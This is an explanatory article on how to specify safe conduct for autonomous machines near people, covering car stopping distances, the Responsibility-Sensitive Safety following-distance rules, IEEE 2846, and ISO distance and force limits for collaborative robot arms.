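# Specifying acceptable conduct for autonomous machines among people

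## What it takes to specify how a machine should behave

An autonomous machine senses its surroundings and chooses its own movements without a person directing each one. Examples include driverless taxis, robot arms that share a workbench with factory staff, delivery and cleaning robots, and the first humanoids. They move among people, many of whom never agreed to work with them. Specifying acceptable conduct for such a machine means writing down what it may, must and must not do near people, precisely enough that someone can later judge whether it complied. Engineers, standards bodies, legislators and courts each do part of this work. Some of the difficulty is technical, but much of it arises because drivers and workers have always relied on judgement that nobody had to write down.

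### A pedestrian in front of a car

Suppose that a pedestrian steps into the road ahead of a car travelling at 30 mph, or 13.4 m/s. The car's stopping distance has two parts, the stretch it covers before the brakes act and the stretch it covers while braking:

d = v·t + v²/(2a)

Here v is the speed, t the reaction time and a the deceleration. A driver who takes 1.5 s to react covers 20.1 m before braking begins, while a machine that takes 0.2 s covers 2.7 m. At a deceleration of 7 m/s², a hard stop on a dry road, both then travel just under 13 m more while braking. The driver stops after about 33 m in total and the machine after about 15.5 m.

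Both reaction times are assumptions. The 1.5 s comes from a literature review by the research body TRL for Brake, a British road safety charity. Britain's Highway Code uses 0.67 s, on the assumption that the driver is alert and unimpaired. The machine's 0.2 s is somewhat optimistic. *A Review of Autonomous Road Vehicle Integrated Approaches* (2021) cites 170 ms for an automatic braking system to detect the need to brake, against 700 ms for a human. *(hu)Man vs. Machine* (Amaritei, Blackadder and colleagues, 2026) reports a measured delay of 277 ms in the software of a student team's driverless racing car.

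Much depends on when reaction time is taken to end. *COLA* (2023), a study of computing delays in self-driving vehicles, defines it as the interval between an event and the vehicle's driving decision, so the time the brakes need must be added. Schoettle (2017), in *Sensor Fusion*, found no published figures for whole vehicles and, after talking to people familiar with their design, settled on 0.5 s in good conditions. With that value the machine stops in a little under 20 m, still a far shorter distance than the driver needs.

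Faster perception shortens only the reaction distance, though. The braking distance grows with the square of the speed, and it doubles on a wet road, where Schoettle halves the friction. If the pedestrian appears 10 m ahead on a dry road, the human driver hits them at the full 30 mph, and the machine with a 0.2 s reaction hits them at just under 20 mph. Even a machine that reacted instantly would hit them at about 14 mph. To stop in time, the machine with the 0.2 s reaction would have to be doing less than 23.5 mph before the pedestrian stepped out. Even with quicker sensors, how fast to drive past a place where somebody might step out remains a question of conduct.

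Graubohm, Salem and colleagues (2023), in *On Assumptions with Respect to Occlusions in Urban Environments*, worked the question through for a street with large parked vehicles, any of which could hide a child. They solved the stopping equation for speed, which gives

v < √(t²a² + 2as) − ta

where s is the distance to the point at which a hidden person could enter the car's path. Their simulated car had to stay below that speed for as long as a person could still get in front of it. The assumptions were well short of the worst case: a pedestrian walking at 1.6 m/s, braking at 6.5 m/s², and a full second of reaction time to cover the mechanical response as well as detection. On a 50 km/h street, passing a camper van with 1 m of clearance, the car had to start slowing about 20 m before the van and drop briefly below 1 m/s, slower than a walk.

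In a second simulation, three such vans stood in a narrow 30 km/h street, and the car passed each with about 33 cm to spare. The trip took 29.1 s instead of 16.8 s. With pessimistic assumptions (slow reactions, black ice, sprinting pedestrians), it took 76 s. Graubohm and colleagues deliberately chose a hard case. Roof sensors can see over low parked cars, and with generous clearance the limit hardly applies. Yet even the car that took 29.1 s could not avoid every collision, since people can run much faster than 1.6 m/s. Graubohm and colleagues conclude that developers lack the standing to settle such a trade-off and that it needs public debate. Meanwhile, the developers of every driverless car on the road have already made some choice about it, because programming no slowing also means accepting a risk.

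### What else machine speed changes

Many automated systems rely on a person to take over when needed, and that person may be too slow. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews research on cars whose drivers may look away but must take back control on request. It cites an earlier analysis of 520 cases, which found mean takeover times from 0.69 s to 19.79 s depending on the study, with an average of 2.72 s. At 30 mph a car travels more than 36 m in 2.72 s, further than the driver in the example needed for the entire stop. A minority of drivers take much longer than the rest, so the average makes the system look better than it is. Asking earlier helps, but if the request comes too early, drivers may take it for a false alarm, according to research that Liang and colleagues discuss.

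Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, studied cars on real roads in which the system steers and controls speed while the driver must watch the road throughout. They isolated 2,031 takeovers in which the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the assistance switched off. For each, they computed the time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed. In 78.5% of cases, the lowest time to collision was smaller in the five seconds after the switch than in the five seconds before. Where the takeover involved braking, the average time to collision reached its minimum about 1.2 s after the switch. A gap keeps closing until someone brakes hard enough, so these results don't prove that drivers made things worse. But a designer who relies on the driver as the safeguard has to allow for that extra second.

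Remote driving also adds delay. In field tests over a 5G network, *End-to-End Latency Measurement Methodology for Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation* (2026) reports about 0.5 s of lag on top of the operator's own reaction time. The network accounts for only about 15 ms of that, and most of the rest comes from the camera and the vehicle's steering hardware, so a better connection would reduce the lag only slightly.

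People near the machine have a different problem: they need to predict what it will do. *Pedestrian Behavior Prediction for Automated Driving* (2020) looked at how human drivers behave when somebody crosses in front of them. In one scenario, the driver braked to keep the time to collision above roughly 2 s, which at 30 mph means about 27 m. An automated vehicle with faster reflexes could wait until it was 16 m away, then brake hard and stop without hitting anyone, but to the pedestrian it would look like a driver who had not seen them. The study therefore recommends that automated vehicles imitate defensive human drivers, even though this gives up some of the advantage of their faster reflexes. *What Timing for an Automated Vehicle to Make Pedestrians Understand* (Liu, Hirayama and colleagues, 2020) concluded that a pedestrian should grasp the vehicle's intention within 0.5 to 6.5 s of looking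 at it. These figures are rough because the study had thirteen participants.

Speed also means that people must make some decisions in advance, because nobody can consult a supervisor or a lawyer in 0.2 s. The software computes the car's path during the trip, on streets its developers may never have pictured, but the margins and priorities that govern the computation are set before the trip. A human driver chooses a speed and answers for it individually after a crash, whereas the developers of automated vehicles, as Graubohm and colleagues point out, choose speeds for whole fleets. One poor assumption about parked vans then affects how the fleet drives past every parked van in the city until somebody changes the software.

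### Norms, constraints and monitors

Writers on this subject come from law, robotics and traffic engineering, and they use some of the same words for different things. Here, a *norm* is a legal or social rule that permits, requires or forbids an action in a given situation. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (Sifakis, 2026) distinguishes norms from physical constraints by noting that concrete barriers make it impossible for a car to go on, whereas a red light only forbids it. Traffic laws are legal norms. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), a thesis on machines that learn to follow norms, uses queuing as its example of a social norm. It also distinguishes norms that regulate conduct from norms that define what something counts as. A machine needs both kinds, because it cannot give way at a crossing without some rule for what counts as a crossing.

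A *specification* is a statement of required behaviour precise enough for somebody to judge a machine's conduct against it. Graubohm and colleagues turned the norm "slow down where people may step out" into a specification by writing a speed formula and filling in values for braking and walking speed. To do this, they had to choose four or five numbers that no traffic code provides.

Once a specification exists, engineers can build it into the machine in two ways. A *behavioural constraint* rules out certain actions, even if the planner (the software that selects the next movement) would otherwise select them. For example, a robot arm's drive may be unable to exceed a set speed. A *runtime monitor* is a component that checks planned or actual behaviour during operation and can override it, for instance by braking when the planned path comes too close to a person. *Constitutional governance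 for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026) makes a related distinction for software agents in buildings, between "regimentation", which makes violations impossible by construction, and "enforcement", which detects and penalises them. A runtime monitor falls between the two because it detects a violation but intervenes before harm occurs.

A hard constraint allows no exceptions, so a car that can never cross a solid line will wait indefinitely behind a fallen tree. A monitor can make exceptions, but it is only as reliable as its sensors, and it needs time to act.

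Prohibitions alone are also not enough to specify conduct. Sifakis divides a machine's goals into invariant ones, which must hold at every moment, such as never colliding, and transient ones, such as reaching a destination. A parked car satisfies nearly every invariant goal. A specification must therefore also include how much progress the machine must make for its passengers and the traffic behind it. The 76-second trip past three camper vans is an example of caution alone setting the speed.

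Two more terms come from road vehicles. An *automated driving system* (ADS) is the hardware and software that does the whole driving task while it is engaged. Its *operational design domain* (ODD) is the set of places and conditions its developers designed it for, such as certain streets in daylight without snow. The ODD limits what the specification has to cover, but conditions can move outside the ODD during a trip, for example if snow starts to fall.

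For that case the system needs a *minimal risk condition*, the stable state, usually a stop, that it tries to reach when it cannot or should not continue. Faults inside the ODD can also require one. *Toward the Right Analytical Model and System Software for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) explains that this is because the software's response time varies from moment to moment, and engineers can often bound it only with a certain probability. Rare overruns will still happen on the road, and a fail-safe manoeuvre must be ready when they do. Whether stopping carries the least risk depends on where the vehicle stops.

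### Verification and validation

Engineers distinguish *verification*, which is checking that a machine meets its specification, from *validation*, which is checking that the specification is the right one. In the simulated street, verification would mean checking that the car never exceeds the speed the formula allows. This would not show whether 1.6 m/s is a sensible speed to assume for a child, which is a matter for validation.

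Euro NCAP, Europe's car safety rating programme, runs a test in which a child-sized dummy emerges at 5 km/h from behind a parked vehicle. Graubohm and colleagues note that young children can run twice that fast, so a car may pass the test and still have no margin for a child chasing a ball. Because the test measures the response to an imminent collision, it also gives no guidance on slowing down beforehand.

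A specification can also be too demanding. The European Union's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles require a vehicle to slow by at least 20 km/h before hitting a pedestrian who comes out from behind an obstruction. Graubohm and colleagues consider this physically impossible in some scenarios, because the pedestrian may appear too close to the vehicle.

Specifications also go out of date. According to *Drivers overestimate stopping distances* (2026), by the British motoring organisation The AA, the country's official typical stopping distances have not changed since the 1960s. At 30 mph, the Highway Code's thinking time of 0.67 s gives a thinking distance of 9 m, less than half the 20.1 m that follows from TRL's estimate. An examiner can verify that a learner knows the official table, but validating that the table describes real drivers requires evidence from outside the test.

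Verification is also difficult when a machine relies on components that learned from data. Sifakis says that safety-critical tasks require a failure rate of about one in 100 million hours of operation, and judges that current AI components cannot achieve this. If he is right, verification can reduce but not eliminate doubt about such a machine, and people will have to keep checking its conduct after release.

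### Five forms of specification

A specification of acceptable conduct can take five forms. A physical envelope limits distance, speed or force so that the machine can still avoid harm under stated assumptions, as the following-distance formula in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety does for cars. A formal rule restates a law or custom in logic that a computer can evaluate as true or false. A principle in words, such as an instruction not to startle people, leaves its application to the machine's software. A comparison with a human measures the machine against a real or modelled person, as British law does with its standard of a careful and competent driver. A statistical outcome sets an acceptable rate of harm, such as injuries per million miles, without specifying how the machine should behave in each encounter.

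These forms can lead to different judgments of the same event. A car that passes a parked van at 30 mph and brakes 0.2 s after a child appears has done better than a human driver could at that speed. It has also violated any envelope that requires it to be able to stop within the distance it can see. The nine cases that follow test each form.

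## A formula for following distance: Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of mathematical rules that define how much room an automated car must keep from other road users and what it must do when it has too little. Researchers at Mobileye, an Israeli company that makes driver-assistance and self-driving technology, proposed it in 2017. They started from law, though the rules they wrote set physical limits on how the car moves.

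In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua sought a safety argument that did not depend on mileage. They estimated that human driving causes one fatal accident in about a million hours, and that society would expect machines to do a thousand times better. Demonstrating that level of safety on the road would take some 30 billion miles, and any change to the planning software would mean starting again. A proof about the planner's rules would avoid this testing. But no proof can guarantee that a car will never be in a crash, because a car in the middle lane of a motorway can do nothing if the vehicles around it close in. So they aimed for a car that never causes an accident. They drew on tort law's duty of care, which obliges people to act with reasonable care when they could harm others.

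They put this duty into five plain rules. A driver should not hit the car in front, should not cut in recklessly, should wait for others to give right of way instead of taking it, should be careful where visibility is poor, and should prevent an accident whenever they can without causing another. The rest of the model turns these rules into inequalities.

### The minimum gap

Two cars are travelling in a single lane, the front one at v_f and the rear one at v_r. In the worst case, the front car brakes at b_max, the hardest braking the model allows for, while the rear car is accelerating at a. The rear car keeps accelerating for its whole reaction time r, then brakes at only b_min, the weakest braking the rules permit.

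During the reaction time the rear car covers v_r·r + a·r²/2 and reaches a speed of v_r + a·r. Braking from that speed takes a further (v_r + a·r)²/(2·b_min). The front car, meanwhile, travels v_f²/(2·b_max) before it stops. The gap has to make up the difference:

d = v_r·r + a·r²/2 + (v_r + a·r)²/(2·b_min) − v_f²/(2·b_max)

If the result is negative, the required gap is zero.

The formula compares only the places where the cars stop, so the proof must also rule out a collision before then. It does so by assuming that b_min is smaller than b_max. Once the two cars have the same speed, the front car is slower from then on, and the gap shrinks until both have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or at the end. In *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, a restatement of the model for logicians and software scientists, Hasuo (2022) stresses that the proof depends on b_min being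 smaller than b_max.

*Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) examines cases where the following vehicle brakes harder than the one ahead. Suppose a lorry can brake at only 4 m/s² and the car behind it brakes at 8 m/s², with both travelling at 20 m/s. The car takes 0.5 s to react, accelerating at 2 m/s² during that time. The formula gives a required gap of zero because it compares only stopping distances, and the car's is shorter. But the car gains 1.9 m on the lorry before their speeds match, so it would hit the lorry if the initial gap were any smaller than that. The paper adds a second formula for such cases.

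For ordinary cars, Hasuo quotes example values of a = 2, b_min = 4 and b_max = 8 m/s². Let both cars travel at 20 m/s (72 km/h). With a reaction time of 1.5 s, the TRL estimate for a human driver, the gap is 30 + 2.25 + 66.1 − 25, or 73.4 m. With 0.5 s it is 40.4 m, almost exactly the familiar two-second rule, and with 0.1 s it is 28.0 m. Even a car that reacted instantly would need 25 m, since it may brake half as hard as the car in front. The same calculation with other values of b_max gives these gaps:

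| Hardest braking assumed for the front car | r = 1.5 s | r = 0.5 s | r = 0.1 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s² | 65.0 m | 32.0 m | 19.7 m |
| 8 m/s² | 73.4 m | 40.4 m | 28.0 m |
| 10 m/s² | 78.4 m | 45.4 m | 33.0 m |
| no limit | 98.4 m | 65.4 m | 53.0 m |

"No limit" means assuming that the car in front can stop instantly. At a reaction time of 0.5 s, this adds 25 m to the gap required for b_max = 8 m/s², about twice the distance saved by cutting the machine's reaction time to 0.1 s. If the rear car commits to braking at 6 m/s² instead of 4, the 40.4 m gap falls to 22.0 m.

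The rear car cannot determine how well the car ahead can brake. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe the choice of b_max as a trade-off between soundness and usefulness. A very high value makes the assumption almost always true but disrupts normal traffic flow, while a low one keeps traffic moving but will sometimes be wrong. They argue that regulators should set the parameters, because these determine what every driver, human or robotic, may assume about everyone else.

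The rear car may still avoid a crash when a value is wrong. If the front car brakes at 10 m/s² when the model allowed for 8, the proof no longer holds, but the rear car can still stop in time from 40.4 m behind by braking at 4.4 m/s² instead of 4. Whether it can brake harder than b_min depends on what b_min stands for. Hasuo treats it as the hardest braking that is still comfortable, so the car can brake much harder if necessary. Koopman and colleagues treat it as the car's minimum braking capability, so the car may not be able to brake any harder.

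### The proper response

Under RSS, a situation is dangerous when the gap is smaller than d. The rear car must then make a "proper response". During the reaction time, it may do anything except accelerate faster than a. After that, it must brake at b_min or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. If it stops, it must stay stopped until the gap is safe. The front car must not brake harder than b_max.

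The argument that this prevents collisions is an induction over time. A car starts its trip from a standstill in a situation that is not dangerous. While the gap stays above d, the cars do not collide, because d is never negative. If the gap shrinks to d, the rear car begins its proper response at that moment, and d is defined as the distance this response needs. The response ends with a safe gap or a stationary car. Either outcome returns the situation to its starting point, so the argument repeats.

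With many vehicles around, the car works out its response to each one separately and obeys the strictest limit. This works because the duties never conflict. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues explain that if a car also had to speed up whenever someone approached fast from behind, it might have to accelerate and brake at once.

The rules don't depend on how the planner works, so engineers can use them as a runtime monitor. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) describes this arrangement, known as a simplex architecture. An advanced controller drives while a simple one stands by with the proper response. A decision module switches to the simple controller when the gap condition fails, and switches back when the gap is safe again with some margin. The proof then covers a car whose planner is too complicated to verify. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) proved the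 following-distance rule collision-free in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine continuous motion with discrete decisions. Its method extends the proof from the model to Python code that can run in a simulator.

A proper response can be harsh for passengers, as Hasuo notes, so a good planner keeps well away from the point that triggers it.

### Lanes, junctions and hidden people

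The sideways rule follows the same pattern. Two cars side by side may each drift towards the other with acceleration a_lat for the reaction time, after which both must brake sideways at b_lat until the drift stops. They must then still be at least μ apart, a margin for the small wobbles of normal driving. If v1 and v2 are the sideways speeds of the left and right car, counted as positive to the right, and u1 = v1 + a_lat·r and u2 = v2 − a_lat·r are their speeds after the reaction time, the required distance is

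d_lat = μ + (v1 + u1)·r/2 + u1²/(2·b_lat) − (v2 + u2)·r/2 + u2²/(2·b_lat)

or just μ if the terms after it add up to less than zero. For illustration, let r be 0.5 s and both a_lat and b_lat 1 m/s². Two cars running exactly parallel then need 0.5 m plus μ. If one is already drifting towards the other at 0.5 m/s, they need about 1.1 m plus μ.

A situation counts as dangerous only when the cars are too close both lengthways and sideways. Each car's duty depends on which of these distances became unsafe last. Cars travelling side by side are already too close lengthways, so if one drifts towards the other, the sideways distance becomes unsafe last and the drifting car must stop its drift. The same rule gives the duty in a reckless cut-in to the driver who cuts in.

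At junctions, the car with priority may drive on as normal as long as the other car can still stop short of its path. But priority does not excuse a preventable crash. If a car is stuck in the middle of a junction after its light has turned red, a driver with a green light must brake if there is enough room to stop.

The same method applies to pedestrians, with different numbers. On a residential street, pedestrians have priority. The car must be able to stay out of a circle around each one. For someone standing still, a delay of 0.5 s and an acceleration and braking rate of 2 m/s² give a radius of 50 cm. For someone running at 10 km/h, the paper gives about 15 m, although the same values in the formula yield only about 5 m. On a road with a pavement, the car has priority and may assume that people on the pavement will not suddenly run out.

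People and vehicles that the car cannot see are harder to handle. A car that allowed for road users moving at any speed behind every corner could never pull out of a side road. RSS therefore lets the car exclude two kinds of "unreasonable" situations: those in which a hidden road user is moving faster than a set limit, and those that could only have arisen because somebody had already broken the rules. The limit on assumed speed also covers a child behind a parked car, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues let the car assume that the child will not dart out.

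Graubohm and colleagues made the opposite assumption about their parked camper vans. The two assumptions differ in one parameter, the speed at which a hidden person may enter the road. Graubohm and colleagues set it to 1.6 m/s. If it were zero, the car would not need to slow down. The RSS paper makes this parameter depend on the place on the map and the priority rules there, but gives no value.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use these rules to derive a theorem, which they call utopia, that no collisions can occur if every road user complies. The step extending the theorem to hidden road users is weaker than the rest because, as printed, it covers two road users hidden from each other by a third and does not deal separately with a wall or a fence.

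### Ice, faulty sensors and other drivers

The theorem does not apply when its assumptions are false. Koopman and colleagues went through the ways this can happen in a study funded by Intel, which owned Mobileye at the time. Brakes weaken when hot or wet. Slopes and bends reduce the grip available for stopping. The two cars may also brake on different surfaces on the same stretch of road, for example when the front car's tyres run in a cleared track through snow and the rear car's tyres run just beside it on ice.

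They calculated gaps for two cars at 25 m/s (90 km/h) under different braking conditions. On good roads, with the rear car braking at no less than 0.6 g and the front car at no more than 1 g, the gap is 40.5 m. With the rear car on ice and no limit on the front car's braking, it is 727 m. A car that always kept the second distance would be safe but of no practical use. They propose dividing the operational design domain into many smaller domains, such as flat dry road or icy hill, each with its own limits and its own proof. The remaining uncertainty is whether the car has correctly recognised which domain it is in, and prior knowledge can help with this. If a ball rolls into the street, the car should switch to a mode that accounts for a possible child. On a bridge in near-freezing weather, it should switch to one that accounts for possible ice.

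Sensors also introduce errors. If the car measures the front car's speed as 20 m/s when it is really 18, the 40.4 m gap in the example should have been 45.1 m. Missing the front car entirely is worse. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want dangerous sensing mistakes to occur no more than once in a billion hours, and propose combining three independent sensing systems by majority vote. If each system misses a danger, or reports one that isn't there, with probability at most p, the majority is wrong with probability at most 6·c·p², where c measures how far the failures tend to coincide. With c close to 1, each system must fail no more than about once in 100,000 hours, a rate developers can check against recorded data.

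Whether the car meets the target then depends on c. If the systems always failed together, voting would not help and the car would miss the target by a factor of 10,000. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that cameras and radar fail for different reasons, and that even in the same fog, cameras miss objects while lidar (laser ranging) detects objects that aren't there. This is plausible, but they present no measurements of c.

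Delay is easier to account for because it is added directly to r. This is useful for designs that move part of the computing out of the car, which *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) covers. An extra half second, about the lag in the remote-driving tests over 5G, would raise the 40.4 m gap to 56.5 m.

Other people's behavior is the hardest part to control. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019) calls it unrealistic to expect all drivers to follow the rules exactly. Mobileye's own *Vision Zero* (2019), which adapts RSS to assist human drivers, offers mathematical guarantees that hold only if everyone complies. The RSS rule about avoiding accidents partly addresses this. When another car fails to respond properly, the automated car must take evasive action if it can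 do so without breaching its duties to anyone else. It plans that action by assuming that the other car will carry on as it is, which will be wrong if the other driver panics and swerves.

### Blame and harm

Under RSS, a road user is responsible for an accident if they did not make the proper response. Hasuo explains that a vehicle that follows the rules is therefore not responsible for any accident it is in. This appeals to manufacturers, who would otherwise face liability without a clear limit.

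But a blameless car can still hurt people. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues discuss a pedestrian who waits at a red light and then steps out too close for an approaching car to stop. They hold that the car is not responsible for the collision, and conclude that it can drive at normal speed without worrying about the pedestrian. Many human drivers would slow down if the person at the kerb were a child or seemed drunk. Responsibility is also all or nothing, so a collision at walking pace counts the same as one at full speed. Once a car is within the rules, the definition of responsibility gives it no incentive to go slower still.

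Some accidents have no culprit under these rules. Suppose a car swerves at the last moment to avoid a stationary vehicle, and the car behind hits that vehicle. The driver behind was entitled to assume that the driver ahead was keeping a safe distance from whatever was in front. The driver who swerved broke the rules but was not in the collision. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that responsibility is unclear here. The alternative would be to require enough distance to stop for a stationary vehicle hidden by the car ahead. They calculate that distance as 45 m for a car travelling at 30 m/s and braking at 10 m/s², and reject it as more than drivers keep on ordinary highways.

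RSS's creators present it as one interpretation of the duty of care, and accept that court decisions change what that duty means over time. A court can therefore find a car negligent even if it complies with RSS. Researchers who assign fault in simulation have also become cautious about relying on a single formula. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) generates dangerous encounters, holds one vehicle's path fixed and replaces the other's reaction with that of a reference model. It uses RSS only as a secondary check, alongside another model, to see whether the verdict depends on the choice of reference. Its main judgement uses a model that brakes gradually as risk rises, because this is closer to human driving than a switch between safe and unsafe.

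### Fitting the numbers to real driving

Recordings of real traffic are an obvious source for the RSS parameters. *Efficiency performance and safety evaluation of the responsibility-sensitive safety* (Hassanin, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports the largest test among the studies here. It uses 6,146 episodes of car-following on freeways, including 223 near crashes, from a study of everyday driving in Shanghai. The researchers built the RSS distance into two automated speed controllers, one based on a standard formula for how drivers follow the car ahead and the other on repeated short-term planning, and compared the simulated cars with the human drivers in the recordings.

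They found the original distance overly conservative and changed it in two ways. They replaced the worst-case acceleration during the reaction time with the car's actual acceleration a moment earlier, and they added a small gap for cars at a standstill. The modified version allowed higher average speeds and smaller gaps. RSS made at least 80% of the near crashes less severe. In most of the near crashes, the lowest time to collision rose on average from 1.53 s to 3.44 s with the first controller and from 1.65 s to 4.08 s with the second.

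These are large improvements, but they apply to following on freeways, where the formula is simplest, and the averages exclude a minority of the near crashes. The first modification, setting the acceleration to zero, also means the proof covers fewer cases. In the earlier example with r = 0.5 s, it shortens the gap from 40.4 m to 35 m, but the proof no longer covers a car that starts to accelerate just as the one ahead brakes. This may be acceptable for a machine, since its designers can stop it from accelerating at such a moment, which they can't do with a human driver.

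Other work fits the parameters to data. *RSS Model Calibration and Evaluation for AV Driving Safety* (2021) treats this as an optimisation problem. It uses both safe and near-crash driving, so it does not need a large collection of accidents, and evaluates the result on traffic data from Los Angeles. The Arizona Commerce Authority's *Naturalistic Driving Behavior* describes a project, with Mobileye among its members, that is looking for representative values in existing American driving data. *SafeCast* (2025), which predicts how nearby vehicles will move, starts from fixed values such as a reaction time of 0.8 s on highways, but estimates acceleration and braking limits from data because these vary with weather, road surface and driving style.

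Such data can show how hard people brake, but someone must still decide how much risk is acceptable, such as whether a machine should plan for the hardest braking in a thousand cases or in a million. Many people also follow too closely, so fitting the model to ordinary following distances would make their habit the standard.

### IEEE 2846

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had asked regulators to settle the values, but the industry took up the matter first, through the IEEE, an international association of engineers that also writes technical standards. Its working group first met in January 2020. In Fierce Sensors' *New safety standard governs self-driving cars*, the group's chairman Jack Weast, an Intel engineer and co-author of the Koopman study, recalls that some people in the industry would accept only perfect safety, which he says would limit automated cars to 5 mph or less. The group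 instead asked what drivers assume about one another, and drew on RSS and other research. About 30 organisations took part with one vote each, including Ford, Uber, Waymo, Zoox and Nvidia.

IEEE (2022) published the result in April as standard 2846-2022. For a set of traffic scenarios, it lists the minimum assumptions about the "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour of other road users that developers must include in their safety models. It does not require them to use RSS. When one car follows another, for example, the developer must consider how hard the car ahead might brake (b_max in the Mobileye formula), but the standard does not set the figure. One company could choose 8 m/s² and another 10, and in the worked example their cars' following distances would differ by 5 m.

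The IEEE standard excludes errors of perception and prediction, and IEEE states that it does not guarantee the safety of the overall system. The standard therefore covers the part of the problem that RSS formalises, but not the sensing errors on which the proof's real-world value depends. A developer who complies has considered the listed assumptions but may still have chosen poor values for them.

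A companion document, the recommended practice 3321-2024, describes ways to identify the values for a given situation and to validate them by checking the safety model's resulting behavior against performance goals (IEEE, 2024). It does not supply the values themselves. Weast told Fierce Sensors that the standard gives governments a baseline from which to write rules suited to their own roads. An amendment, 2846a-2025, adds scenarios and types of road user, and the working group now lists no active projects.

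## Distance and force limits for robot arms, and why humanoids strain them

Standards for factory robots specify the kind of numbers that IEEE 2846 leaves to each car developer, such as how fast to assume a person will walk towards a machine and how hard the machine may press on that person's chest. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published most of these figures in a 2016 technical specification, ISO/TS 15066, and has since moved them into ISO 10218-2:2025, part of its main standard for industrial robots. The American edition also includes the guidance in its main text, according to Robot Today's *Humanoid Robotics Standards HEIS 2026 vs. the International Landscape* (2026).

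The 2025 standard replaces the term "collaborative robot" with "collaborative application", because the safety of an arm depends on its task, its tool and the people around it. An arm that may be harmless when it hands over foam blocks is dangerous when it holds a blade.

Two methods allow an arm to work near people without a fence. Speed and separation monitoring is a runtime monitor in which sensors track people and the arm slows or stops before anyone can reach it. Power and force limiting, which works mainly as a behavioural constraint, allows the arm to touch people, but only gently.

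### The gap around a moving arm

Suppose that a laser scanner watches the floor around an arm and a worker walks towards it. The arm must come to rest before the worker arrives, which requires a gap of

S = v_h·(T_r + T_s) + v_r·T_r + S_s + C + Z

The person walks at v_h and the robot moves towards them at v_r. T_r is the time the system needs to detect the person and begin braking, T_s is the time the robot then takes to stop, and S_s is the distance it covers while stopping. C allows for a hand that reaches into the sensor's field before the sensor detects it. Z covers errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

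Unless the system measures the person's speed, engineers must assume 1.6 m/s, the same figure that Graubohm and colleagues used for their hidden pedestrian. Let the robot move at 1.0 m/s, react in 0.1 s and stop in 0.4 s over 0.2 m, with 0.3 m for the two margins together. The gap is then

1.6 × 0.5 + 1.0 × 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 = 1.40 m

The person's own walking accounts for 0.80 m of the 1.40 m gap. Halving the reaction time to 0.05 s shortens the gap by only 0.13 m. Slowing the arm to 0.5 m/s helps much more. With the same braking, the arm then stops in 0.2 s over 5 cm, and the required gap falls to 0.88 m. A controller can therefore slow the arm in steps as somebody approaches instead of halting it at 1.40 m.

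The formula adds up reaction and braking distances much as RSS does for cars. RSS assumes that other drivers will meet certain duties, such as not braking harder than b_max, but the robot formula gives the worker none. The arm must stop in time even if the worker keeps walking towards it while looking at a phone. This is practical in a factory because the arm stops within 20 cm. The calculation doesn't cover someone who runs or trips towards the arm, because they move faster than 1.6 m/s.

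### From a force limit to a speed limit

A robot arm cannot stay a metre away from someone while handing them a part. For applications that allow contact, ISO/TS 15066 sets a maximum force for each of 12 body regions and a maximum pressure for 29 points within them. Both limits are necessary because a narrow edge does more damage than a flat surface at the same force. At the breastbone, the limits are 140 N and 120 N/cm². A tool that touches only 1 cm² of skin reaches the pressure limit first, at 120 N.

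These figures apply to clamped contact, in which the arm traps a body part against something solid and the motors can keep pressing. In transient contact, the arm strikes a body part that is free to recoil, and the force lasts less than about half a second. The specification doubles the limits for transient contact, except at the skull, forehead and face, where it gives no transient allowance. Designers must prevent contact with the head wherever reasonably practicable.

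A controller cannot choose the force of a collision directly, but it can choose the arm's speed. To convert one into the other, engineers treat the collision as two masses meeting across a spring, which represents the body's soft tissue. At the moment of greatest compression, all the energy of the relative motion has gone into the spring:

½·μ·v² = F²/(2k), so v = F/√(μ·k)

F is the force limit, v the relative speed and k the stiffness of the body region. The combined mass μ comes from 1/μ = 1/m_h + 1/m_r, where m_h is the effective mass of the body region and m_r is half the mass of the arm's moving parts plus the full mass of its load.

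Take an arm with 20 kg of moving parts and a 2 kg load, so that m_r is 12 kg. With the specification's values for the human body, the formula gives these speeds:

| Body region | Limit, clamped | Limit, transient | Highest speed, transient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hands and fingers | 140 N | 280 N | 1.35 m/s |
| Forearms and wrists | 160 N | 320 N | 1.22 m/s |
| Abdomen | 110 N | 220 N | 0.72 m/s |
| Chest | 140 N | 280 N | 0.58 m/s |
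| Face | 65 N | none | none |

The hand tolerates the highest speed because it moves aside easily and has an effective mass of only 0.6 kg, compared with 40 kg for the chest. The designer must use the lowest speed for any region the arm could hit. If the arm could reach a face, and the designer used the clamped limit of 65 N as the maximum force, the arm would have to slow to 0.13 m/s. A heavier load also lowers the speed limit. With 10 kg in the gripper instead of 2 kg, the chest limit falls from 0.58 to 0.48 m/s.

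The speed limit does little to protect a trapped hand, because the force on it comes from the motors. The drives must therefore limit that force, and the layout should leave room to pull the hand free.

The pressure limits come from an experiment at the University of Mainz in Germany. Researchers pressed a probe against 29 points on the bodies of 100 healthy adults and recorded the pressure at which each volunteer first felt pain. The specification uses the 75th percentile of the readings at each point. About three quarters of the volunteers already felt pain at that pressure, so contact within the limits can still hurt. The force limits come from a separate review of injury research and are meant to prevent anything worse than a minor injury such as a bruise.

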